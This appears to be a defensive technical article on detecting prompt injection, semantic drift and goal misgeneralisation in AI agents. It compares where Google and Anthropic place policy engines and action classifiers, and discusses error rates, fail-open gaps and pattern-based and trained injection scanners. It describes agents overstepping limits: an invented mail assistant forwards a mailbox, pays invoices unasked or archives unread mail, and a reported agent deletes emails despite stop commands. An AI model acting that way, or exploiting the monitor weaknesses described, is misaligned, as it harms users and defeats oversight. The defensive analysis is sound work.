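# Detecting prompt injection, semantic drift and goal misgeneralisation in AI agents before the policy check

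## The three failures and the point at which they are checked

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. The tools may let it search a mailbox, run a command or pay a bill, so an error in the model's output can have effects outside the conversation. Developers therefore put checks between the model and its tools. Some checks apply written rules about which actions may run. Others are detectors, which are programs (often language models themselves) that look for signs that the agent has strayed from its user's task. An agent can stray because an attacker planted an instruction in something it read (prompt injection), because its interpretation of the task shifted over many steps (semantic drift), or because training gave it a goal that only resembled the intended one (goal misgeneralisation).

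### The agent loop and the policy engine

The model in an agent only requests operations, and the surrounding program carries them out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which a developer gives the model a list of tools and the required format for their inputs. When the model needs a tool, it outputs a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and parameters. After carrying out the operation, the program adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either requests another tool or stops with an answer.

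*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and two details bear on detection. Each new query to the model contains the conversation so far, including tool results, so a sentence that entered at step three can still influence step forty. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter substitute, a step Bolin calls compaction.

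Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the sequence of actions and results so far, and $M_t$ is any memory the agent keeps between sessions. The next action $a_t$ is a sample from the model given $p$, $Tr_{t-1}$ and $M_t$. Only $p$ is sure to come directly from the user.

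After the model requests a tool call and before the call runs, a policy engine outside the agent decides from written rules whether to allow it. In Microsoft's example for its Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such rules, the engine checks the recipient of an outgoing email and denies the call if the address is outside the company. Before the engine applies a rule, the surrounding program can also pass it results from classifiers and other detectors as evidence. A pre-policy check is a detector whose result is available before the engine makes its final decision. Not all products separate detectors from the policy engine in this way. Google Cloud, for example, uses the name "policy engine" for a service in which a language model judges both whether an action follows the administrator's rules and whether it fits the user's request.

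Here, "policy evaluation" means applying access rules to a proposed action. Microsoft uses the phrase this way for its Agent Governance Toolkit, which allows each call, refuses it or requires approval. The phrase has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward. There, a policy is the function that chooses a system's actions, and evaluating it means estimating how much reward it will earn. The literature on goal misgeneralisation grew out of reinforcement learning, so readers will meet both senses.

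### One mail assistant, three ways to go wrong

In this invented example, a user asks an assistant to summarise her new mail and file the invoices. The assistant can read, forward and archive messages, save attachments and make payments, because she asks it to do all of these things on other days.

In the first version, one of the new emails is from a stranger who tells the assistant to forward everything in the mailbox to an outside address, and the assistant does so.

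The second version has no attacker. The assistant files a few invoices, notices their due dates and begins to sort by date. Then it flags the urgent ones and prepares transfers for them. Each step looks like a small extension of the one before, but by the fortieth the assistant is treating the instruction to file invoices as an instruction to pay them.

In the third case, the developers trained the assistant in simulated mailboxes where it could archive only messages it had already dealt with, so an empty inbox always meant that all the mail had been handled. The user's real mailbox has no such restriction, and the assistant archives her unread messages until none are left.

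### Prompt injection

The forwarded mailbox is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the assistant but writes something that it will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to the way language models work. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this because database software can keep commands separate from data. A language model does not have this separation and simply predicts the next token, or fragment of a word, from a single run of text. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully prevented, and that designers should aim to make it rarer and less harmful.

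In direct prompt injection, the user gives the agent an instruction meant to override the developer's limits. Siu and colleagues describe a customer who tells a company's service agent to disclose the company's confidential pricing method. A detector that compares the agent's actions only with the user's request will miss this attack, because the user asked for the disclosure. The detector also has to compare the actions with the developer's instructions.

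Outside text can contain instructions that an agent should follow. For example, a supplier's email may ask the recipient to file an invoice under March, and doing so is part of the job. Siu and colleagues therefore count an action as the result of indirect injection only if an unauthenticated source directed it and it fails to serve the user's objective. They write the second condition as $H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 0$, where $o_0$ is the objective and $H_a$ is an idealised judge that returns 1 when an action serves that objective. Real detectors can only approximate this judge.

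The definition conflicts with one of the paper's own examples, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which of the user's stored payment methods to use. Buying the ingredients serves the objective, so the action passes the formal test, but the paper classes it as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. An invoice email that names a new bank account would pose the same problem for the mail assistant, and a detector that checks only whether the action fits the task would probably miss the violation.

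### Semantic drift

"Semantic drift" has no settled definition for agents. In the broad sense, it is a gradual change in what the agent takes its task to be, with or without an attacker. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes it similarly, as progressive deviation from the original intent, and gives the example of a financial agent whose reports gradually shift from the language of risk to the language of opportunity. The paper's figures on how often this happens all come from simulation, so they are poor evidence about deployed agents.

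*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the distortion of an agent's memory through repeated summarising, and keeps "goal drift" as a separate term for behaviour that moves away from instructions. It measures semantic drift as

$$\delta = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(E(M_T), E(K_{true}))$$

where $E$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two such lists, $M_T$ is the memory after $T$ updates and $K_{true}$ a correct record. An assistant with a flawless record of every invoice would show no drift by this measure even while it paid them.

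Related terms add to the confusion. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), "goal drift" means that a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task, as when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needed. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses "context drift" for a slow erosion of intent over a conversation, though in its experiments the drift levelled off. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents held to their goal well under pressure, but often adopted the drift of weaker agents when given those agents' transcripts to continue from.

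Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) study nearly the reverse in *When Users Change Their Minds*. Their "intent drift" occurs when the user revises a request but the superseded parts still shape the agent's answer or action. A detector that measures distance from the user's first message would flag an agent that correctly followed the revision and pass one that ignored it.

A new step is not always drift, because agents break a task into parts that seldom appear in the request. Siu and colleagues contrast a cooking assistant that checks the pantry before ordering ingredients with one that adds a skillet to the basket because the recipe recommends a certain pan. No outside source told the second assistant to buy the skillet; it went beyond the purchases the user had authorised on its own. Sorting invoices by due date is like checking the pantry, and paying them is like adding the skillet, but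 a detector also has to judge steps that fall between the two.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records a report by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, that an agent called OpenClaw tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop. In her account, reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, she had told it to suggest deletions but not act until she said so, and the agent lost that instruction when her large inbox triggered compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as still unsure whether a leftover instruction to be proactive had contributed. If she is right about compaction, the change was sudden, which fits the account of drift as damaged memory better than the account of drift as gradual change.

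### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines goal misgeneralisation for agents trained by reward as a failure in which the agent, outside its training conditions, keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal. For example, it might avoid obstacles as skilfully as before but navigate to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the definition to any learning system and add the requirement that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, while its behaviour is inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal.

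The mail assistant meets these conditions if it could have read and summarised the messages that it archived. If it had failed because the mail was in a language it could not read, the fault would be in its capability. If the developers had rewarded empty inboxes, the fault would be in the specification, because the assistant would have learned what they asked for. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback was correct. Two versions of the model, one that handles mail and one that empties inboxes, would have behaved alike in the simulated mailboxes and earned the same score. Shah and colleagues explain that which version training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random values from which training starts.

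Their definition of goal misgeneralisation does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it. A goal is a description that fits behaviour across a range of situations, so one archived message establishes very little, since a plain mistake would look the same. Competence makes the failure worse than a breakdown. In one of their experiments, an agent that skilfully followed a misleading partner earned negative reward, while idling or acting at random would usually have earned about nothing.

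### What a detector could catch

Three kinds of check cover different parts of the agent's loop. An input scan examines text before the agent reads it. An action check tests whether a proposed tool call fits what the user asked for. A session monitor examines the sequence of actions so far.

| Failure in the mail example | What there is to see | Checks that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: forwards the mailbox to an outsider | Hostile text in one mail, then an action outside the request | Input scan for the text; action check for the forwarding |
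| Semantic drift: "file" becomes "pay" | A change over time, ending in an action outside the request | Session monitor for the change; action check at the payment |
| Goal misgeneralisation: archives unread mail | An action outside the request, with no hostile text and perhaps no change over time | Action check, if it has the message's status; session monitor, if it notices archiving without reading |

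An input scan cannot detect the second and third failures, because every email in those cases is harmless. The action check appears in all three rows, but each time with a condition. It must compare the payment with the original request rather than with step thirty-nine, and it can flag the archiving only if it has data showing that nobody has read the message.

An action check does not need to find the cause of a dangerous action to block it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the checks on its coding agent, lists four causes: eagerness beyond what the user would approve, honest error, prompt injection, and a model with a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not then see in practice. The response to all four is to block the action. The cause matters more afterwards. A planted instruction stays in the conversation and may take effect on the next attempt,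 while a goal learned in training will come back in other sessions, even if the mailbox has been cleaned up.

### Why permission rules are not enough

Every harmful action in the example uses a permission that the user gave. Microsoft illustrates this with an access token for the messaging service Slack, which is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control can check whether a credential may call a service, but not whether the call is still safe after everything the agent has read. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant with valid database access that inappropriately looks up the user's medical records to suggest recipes.

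Stricter rules help. Microsoft's ban on outside recipients would have stopped the forwarding, but it would also have stopped a reply to a supplier, and it does not address archived mail. A rule could require the user's approval for each risky call, but Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of approval prompts, and it warns that people stop paying close attention.

David C would still rely mainly on limits that do not depend on a model's judgement. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer rights induces to act for them. He recommends that a model processing a stranger's text drop to the stranger's privileges. That is sound where the work allows it, but applied strictly to the mail assistant, it would prevent the assistant from doing its job of filing invoices when they come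 from a new supplier. Rules can limit the damage, but something else still has to judge the actions they permit.

### Two meanings of "stated intent"

A detector that judges permitted actions usually compares them with a stated intent, which can mean either the user's request or the agent's own plan. The plan may appear in the agent's reasoning or in a dedicated record, such as the task plan that Codex updates with a built-in tool. The request and the plan can differ completely. In all three versions of the mail story, the agent's plan might openly list the forwarding, the payments or the archiving, and a comparison of the actions with the plan would find nothing wrong.

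Siu and colleagues also caution that a model's account of which instructions it follows may be a rationalisation after the fact. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier that judges the agent's actions, so that persuasive arguments cannot sway the verdict. When the company gave the classifier both that prose and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. A version given only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

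The user's request is therefore a better standard than the agent's plan for judging what the agent does, though the request often leaves out details. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent started deleting the copies on the remote server, when the user may have meant only those on her own machine. The plan is still some use as evidence, because an agent's reasoning can reveal a harmful aim before any of its actions look wrong. The request and the plan are also easy to confuse when one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so a task that no user authorised looks fully authorised. Anthropic checks the handover itself for this reason.

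### The two error rates

A detector can be wrong in two directions. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through:

$$FPR = \frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}} \qquad FNR = \frac{\text{harmful items passed}}{\text{all harmful items}}$$

Anthropic published both error rates for its two-stage action classifier. The first stage, a fast filter, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees when used alone, and missed 6.6% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. Adding a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the filter flags cut the false-positive rate to 0.4%, which is about 40 harmless calls stopped instead of 850. It also raised the false-negative rate to 17%, or about nine of the 52 overeager actions. The 17% is a rough estimate because the sample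 is so small.

In the mail example, a false positive leaves an invoice unfiled until someone looks at it, while a false negative can give a stranger access to the whole mailbox. The "item" being counted is a passage of text for an input scan, a tool call for an action check, and may be a whole session for a session monitor, so a 1% false-positive rate means a different amount of interruption for each.

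## Where to place the checks and what a verdict does

The consequences of a missed attack or a false alarm depend partly on where the detector sits in the agent's loop and what the surrounding program does with its verdict. Google and Anthropic have both documented their systems in enough detail to compare them, and they run similar checks in different orders.

### One tool call from start to finish

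Suppose the mail assistant opens a supplier's message and then tries to forward it. The mail-reading tool returns the message to the surrounding program, and an input scan can examine the text before the program adds it to the conversation. The scan has no information about how the agent will use the text. The model then reads the conversation and proposes a call to forward the message. An action check can now compare the recipient and content with the user's request, and the policy engine can apply its rules, in either order. If the call runs, its result is new text to scan, and the program adds the call to the record that a session monitor uses.

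| Point in the loop | What a check can use there | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched text, before the agent reads it | The text and its source | The agent reading a planted instruction |
| Proposed call, before it runs | The call, the user's request, earlier calls | The action |
| Task for a second agent, before that agent starts | The instruction and the user's original request | The whole delegated task |
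| Completed call | The result and the record so far | Later actions only |

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, ranks checks before execution above checks after it, because a check that reads logs can raise an alarm but cannot recall a sent email. It reserves log-only checks for cases where a company cannot intercept the agent's calls, as with some agents rented from an outside provider.

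The call that runs must be the one the detector judged. In some sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic's server reviews a call before the user's machine runs it. Users can install small programs, called hooks, that may alter the call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code can deny a call that a hook changed after the review, because the verdict applied to a different input.

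### Google's order: one engine for intent and rules

Google Cloud's semantic governance service puts a gateway between the agent and its model. When the model proposes a tool call, the gateway uses the agent's identity to look up the rules for that agent, then sends the call, the rules and the chat history to the policy engine. There, a language model judges whether the call matches what the user asked for, so a request to summarise a calendar would not justify sending an email. It also judges whether the call complies with the administrator's plain-English constraints, such as a ban on automated refunds above $75. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call in the model's response with a denial message, so the agent never receives the call.

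The intent check is part of the policy engine. An administrator can turn it off, or leave it on for an agent that has no constraints. The service returns only "allow" or "deny", so a call that barely passes the intent check cannot trigger a stricter constraint.

With this order, administrators can change a rule without touching the agent's code, and the same rules apply whichever supported model the agent uses. However, a model must judge every proposed call, including harmless ones. In a sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, approving one refund used 1,859 tokens.

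The order also makes the two checks less independent than they look. Ordinary code could compare a refund with $75 without error, but here a language model interprets the limit. Text planted in the chat history could mislead the model about both the intent and the constraints. Google Cloud calls conventional access control, rate limits and network security essential alongside the service.

### Auto mode's order: rules first, classifier second

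Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, but it checks written rules first. It checks rules that deny an action, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow it, and the first match decides. If no rule matches, read-only actions and edits inside the project folder generally go ahead without review, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Neither product runs its action check strictly before its rules, but both obtain a verdict before the tool runs.

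Most actions never reach the classifier, which saves time and computation. Anthropic accepts unreviewed edits inside the project because a developer can inspect them later through version control. But edits to protected files, including shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings, usually go to the classifier even when an allow rule matches.

Putting deny rules before the classifier does not reduce safety, because the classifier could only have agreed with them or wrongly overruled them. Putting allow rules first is riskier, because any call they match skips the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on.

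Narrow allow rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that such a rule can still let through a destructive argument its author did not anticipate. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which delays each one.

The classifier's "hard deny" rules block an action even if the user asked for it. A listed exception or a user message that names the exact action overrides a "soft deny" rule, so "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting its history. A developer's personal exception can also override an organisation's soft rule. Both kinds of rule are written in prose, which a model interprets. For an action that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule, which applies before the classifier starts.

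### Blocking, warning and asking

In the scheme that Kaptein and colleagues propose, a block ends the whole task, while in Claude Code's auto mode it ends only the attempt. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the boundary. A false positive then usually leads to just one retry, which makes a strict classifier easier to tolerate.

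Retries need a limit because they give a compromised agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If the classifier missed dangerous actions at its measured rate of 17% and each retry were independent, three attempts would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Real retries are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

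Harmless work can reach the same limits. At Anthropic's reported false-positive rate of 0.4%, 20 mistaken denials would take about 5,000 harmless calls if they were evenly spread. But they tend to cluster. Anthropic finds that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. A run with nobody available to answer is harder to handle. In Anthropic's original account, Claude Code terminated such a run at the limit. In the current version, the action is still blocked but the agent keeps working, so the limit no longer stops it from trying again.

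A warning is milder than a block because the agent can still read a document that may be harmless. This matters for a mail assistant, whose job is to read other people's messages. When the input scan in auto mode flags a possible planted instruction, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to the user's request. But the warning works only if the agent follows it, and the attacker is trying to influence the agent. Anthropic therefore backs up the warning with the action classifier, which does not receive the suspicious text.

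The evidence that asking a person is the safest choice is poor. Anthropic has since raised its figure for the share of permission prompts that users approve from 93% to 97%. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Even so, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

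Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people look harder at a few larger decisions than at many small ones. Kaptein and colleagues accordingly hold that a policy should invoke human approval selectively and show the reviewer the relevant history. The approval then becomes part of the session's record, where later rules can check for it. The program also needs a default for when nobody answers. For commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code in auto mode shows a two-minute countdown in the terminal and denies the command if the countdown runs out.

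### Passing a score to the policy engine

A detector can also leave the decision to the policy engine and supply a number as evidence. Kaptein and colleagues offer a general form for rules that could use such evidence. They define each policy $j$ as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is its path (the steps completed so far, with their inputs and outputs), $s^*$ is the proposed action and $\Sigma$ is a record shared across all of the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that running $s^*$ would violate policy $j$. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1.

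In one example, a policy for preventing data leaks scores any action that would send data outside the organisation. The score is the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed, divided by the maximum level. The same email would score 0 if the agent had used only public pages in that session and 0.8 if it had opened a document at level four of five, a difference that a check on the email alone could not detect.

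They require policies to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. A language-model detector usually isn't deterministic, so they treat its run as another step in the path. Its score is recorded, and a fixed rule determines what happens next.

Weak evidence of prompt injection can be used to limit what an agent may do. Suppose an input scan gives a supplier's email a score of 0.4, too low to justify withholding the message. A rule could still stop the mail assistant from writing to new recipients for the rest of the session, while letting it save the attached invoice.

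The engine then combines the policies into one score for the step:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

The engine lets the action pass, blocks it, or "steers" by pausing to add a hint or consult a person, depending on thresholds the organisation sets. Kaptein and colleagues describe $v_i$ as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, but the formula gives that probability only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, even if the same odd sentence in one email triggered all ten. Kaptein and colleagues warn that adding a reasonable policy can push the combined score high enough to interrupt useful work, and they recommend logging the new policy's results before enforcing it.

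The scores in the reference implementation are severity ratings that nobody has yet compared with actual violation rates, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of a violation. Until someone makes that comparison, the formula is better for ranking actions than for estimating risk.

### When a check gives no answer

A detector can crash, time out or return output the program cannot interpret. A system fails open if it then allows the action and fails closed if it refuses. Where a regulator requires the protection, Kaptein and colleagues accept only systems that fail closed, although an outage of the policy engine then stops every agent that depends on it. Auto mode denies an action when its classifier returns no usable verdict. Google's sample configuration likewise sets the gateway's "failOpen" option to false.

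These settings cover a check that breaks, but possibly not one that never starts. Google's gateway calls the policy engine only for requests whose address matches a condition in the configuration. If a developer moves an agent to a model provider that the condition omits, Google Cloud lists the result as no verdict. The "failOpen" option would presumably not help, because the gateway never calls the engine. The service also has a dry-run mode, which logs verdicts but allows every call. This is useful for testing new rules, but leaves the agent unprotected if someone forgets to switch it off.

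Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, describes a rule engine that can fail open without raising an error. The engine denies a call if an unexpected error occurs during evaluation, but if a rule refers to a missing value, it treats the rule's condition as false. If no other rule or outside engine decides, it applies the default action, which is "allow" unless the developer changes it. For example, if a rule denies calls with an injection score above 0.8 and the detector goes down and supplies no score, the rule does not fire and the call may run. It is safer to make "deny" the default and allow a risky call only when a score is present and low.

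### Checks at delegation

Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction can look like a user's request, so auto mode checks delegated work at three points. Before a subagent starts, the classifier reviews its task while the instruction is still recognisable as the main agent's, and it can refuse the delegation. While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the same rules and classifier as the main agent's, and Claude Code ignores any different permission mode in the subagent's settings. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report, because planted text may have diverted the subagent from a task that was harmless at the start.

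If the classifier finds a problem in the final review, Claude Code puts a security warning at the top of the report and still delivers it to the main agent. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code attaches a note saying that the main agent should verify the work. The final review therefore fails open with a notice, unlike the check on individual actions, which fails closed. This preserves useful results from a long task, but it also lets the main agent read the suspect text. The classifier still reviews the risky actions that the main agent takes next.

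A session monitor has a related difficulty, because information about what the subagent read must be returned with its answer. Suppose the mail assistant asks a second agent to summarise a confidential contract and then emails the summary. A monitor that follows only the assistant's own calls has no record that the assistant holds confidential material. Kaptein and colleagues propose copying at least the highest sensitivity level of the data to the main agent's record. They leave open how much else should be copied and which agent should count as responsible for a violation.

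### Rules that hold when detection fails

All of these detectors will sometimes be wrong, which is the main argument for a rule engine that does not depend on them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei that runs entirely outside the language model. "Deontic" rules state what an agent may do, must do and must not do. The prototype intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "mail assistant, forward, mailbox". It then looks for a matching rule and either runs the call or withholds it. If it finds no matching rule, or if the engine hits an error, it refuses the call.

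An attacker may get a planted instruction past the input scan, persuade the agent and fool the action check, but the attack still fails if a rule prohibits the resulting call. Joshi and colleagues compare this with access control in an operating system, which cannot stop someone from tricking a user into running a malicious program but can limit what the program does. They do not try to protect the agent's reasoning, but regard work on protecting it as complementary.

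Their language can express more than allow and deny. In one example, a payments agent may not make a high-value transfer unless it has an approval credential from a named treasury authority, and making the payment creates a duty to file a report. A similar rule for the mail assistant could require the user's signed approval for any payment. It would stop the unauthorised transfers in the drift example even if no monitor had noticed the drift. Duties are weaker than prohibitions because the engine can guarantee that it issues a duty but not that the agent carries it out. It can only track the deadline and alert someone if the agent misses it.

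A written rule also survives changes in the conversation. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish any changes, the classifier treats that as a reason to block, but it has to reread the transcript at each check to find the instruction. Compaction can remove the message, and the protection is then lost, as Summer Yue suspects happened in her case. Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule if they need a firm guarantee.

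But a rule engine protects only against what its rules describe. AgenticRei would reduce archiving unread mail and archiving read mail to the same description, "mail assistant, archive, message". Rules that match the text of a command can also miss the same command written another way. In Anthropic's example, some variants of the upload command do not trigger an "ask" rule for uploading code.

Agents that write and run programs raise a further problem because one approved program can contain many actions. In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the classifier reviews the agent's program once before it runs and does not review the tool calls inside it. Kaptein and colleagues note that such code might also bypass the policy engine by reaching a tool directly. They recommend limiting code execution or confining it to a controlled environment. Either measure has to be applied outside the policy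 engine.

The evidence for AgenticRei is mostly its design. Joshi and colleagues measured decisions in under 10 milliseconds on a single machine, so speed should not be an obstacle, but they simulated credential verification and report no trials against attackers. The guarantee they describe follows from the architecture and holds only if every action passes through the engine with an accurate description of what it will do.

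## Scanning untrusted text for injected instructions

When the mail assistant opens a message, an input scan can use only the text and its source. The simplest scans look for known phrases and take almost no compute. Others pass the text to a small trained classifier or a full language model, and some measure how the text affects a model that reads it. The most demanding scans take as much compute as a second run of the agent. Detecting a planted instruction is also different from detecting its effect, because the agent may never follow it.

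### Pattern rules

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes a detector built from regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. A tutorial for the toolkit, *Prompt Injection Detection & Input Security*, lists seven categories of attack, each with a preset threat level and confidence value. The developer chooses one of three settings. "Strict" flags any match with a confidence of at least 0.3, "balanced" (the default) requires at least 0.5, and "permissive" requires at least 0.7 and a threat level of high or above.

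| What the patterns look for | Threat level | Confidence | Strict and balanced | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to override the agent's instructions | High | 0.9 | Flag | Flag |
| Imitation of the markers that separate turns in a chat | Medium | 0.7 | Flag | Pass |
| Request to adopt an unrestricted persona | High | 0.85 | Flag | Flag |
| False claim about the agent's real instructions | Medium | 0.8 | Flag | Pass |
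| Encoded text | High | 0.8–0.85 | Flag | Flag |
| Secret marker string from the agent's own prompt | Critical | 0.95 | Flag | Flag |
| Claim that the agent agreed to something earlier | Medium | 0.75 | Flag | Pass |

By these figures, strict and balanced, the default, give the same verdict on every built-in category, because no confidence value is below 0.7. They could differ only on a pattern with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5. The tutorial nevertheless recommends strict for finance, healthcare and government, and describes it as catching more borderline inputs. Permissive differs only because its threat-level requirement excludes the three medium categories.

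The confidence value is a label for the category, not a measured probability. The tutorial gives no evidence that nine in ten override matches are attacks, and some of the patterns are very broad. One matches the word "forget" followed by "your", so an email saying "don't forget your receipt" would count as a high-threat attack at every setting. Another matches any unbroken run of 20 or more letters, digits, plus signs and slashes, which would include some parcel numbers and web addresses. Developers can list phrases that the detector should never flag, but they first have to find out which phrases to list.

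The same patterns miss any instruction that is worded differently. A supplier's message that politely asks for copies of all future invoices to go to a new address would match none of the listed categories. GitHub Next's *Canary*, which describes a scanner that GitHub's research group built for untrusted files and messages, reports that regular expressions were too brittle and produced too many false positives, even as a lightweight first stage. The group is trying a trained classifier instead.

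A more careful rule system can add up evidence. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) give each type of match a weight. A prompt that tries to cancel earlier instructions scores 3.6, and a request for encoded output adds 2.8. The combination adds another 2.0 because the two together are more suspicious than either alone, for a total of 8.4. Signs of a classroom or research context subtract 1.2, but only if no rule for overriding, evasion or harmful subjects has matched, so a claim to be doing research does not offset strong evidence. A reviewer can also see which rules produced a score, which is harder with a trained classifier.

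Pattern rules remain useful for attacks with a fixed form. For example, an invoice should not normally contain the hidden markers that separate turns in a chat, and a rule can find them quickly and show what matched.

### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which texts to flag, so it can recognise wording that nobody wrote a rule for. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a widely available example. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of it, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Both are small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

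Meta trained the classifier on texts labelled benign or malicious. The benign texts include web pages, user prompts and ordinary instructions. The malicious ones include known attacks, synthetic attacks and attacks that testers devised against earlier versions. Meta also penalised overconfident predictions on benign prompts, to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. The classifier gives each new text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the program treats the text as an attack.

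Meta narrowed its definition of malicious text between the two versions. The first Prompt Guard was meant to flag any text that might divert an agent from its goal, but it produced too many false positives because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect only explicit jailbreak techniques, which are recognisable tricks for overriding a model's instructions. It should catch a crude attempt to take over the mail assistant. The polite request for copies of future invoices is outside its scope, and even a person could not tell from the text alone whether that request was legitimate.

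Chennabasappa and colleagues compared the first Prompt Guard with two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 on the English attacks in Meta's private test set, setting each model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of the attacks, while the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%. The smaller model took 19 milliseconds to scan 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics chip, compared with 92 for the larger one, but it is weaker in languages other than English.

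The improvement was smaller in agent tasks. The researchers tested the larger model on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks with attacks planted in the tool results. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 47.7% to 47.0%. A classifier that catches 97.5% of explicit jailbreaks stopped only 57% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. Many instructions that work on an agent probably do not look like jailbreaks. All the attacks were of one type, and Meta cautions that Prompt Guard may not be enough against a wider range.

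Long documents add a complication. Small classifiers of this kind usually have a limit on how much they can process at once, often 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. To scan a contract, a program has to split it into pieces and flag the document if any piece scores above the threshold. The false-positive rate for the document is then much higher than for a single piece. If each piece of a harmless document has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 pieces is

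$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{20} \approx 0.18$$

Real errors are not independent, since a document about computer security might trigger false alarms throughout. Still, a developer should set the threshold using whole documents of realistic length. The pieces should also overlap, because an instruction split between two pieces can look harmless in each.

### Why harmless text gets flagged

Words such as "ignore" are common in attacks but less common in the ordinary text used for training. A classifier can therefore reduce its training error by treating the word as evidence of an attack, without learning what the sentence means. In an example from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), a programmer asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code. A popular open-source classifier from ProtectAI gave most of its attention to the word "ignore" and labelled the question an attack.

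To measure the problem, they built a test called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then calculated for each word $w$

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

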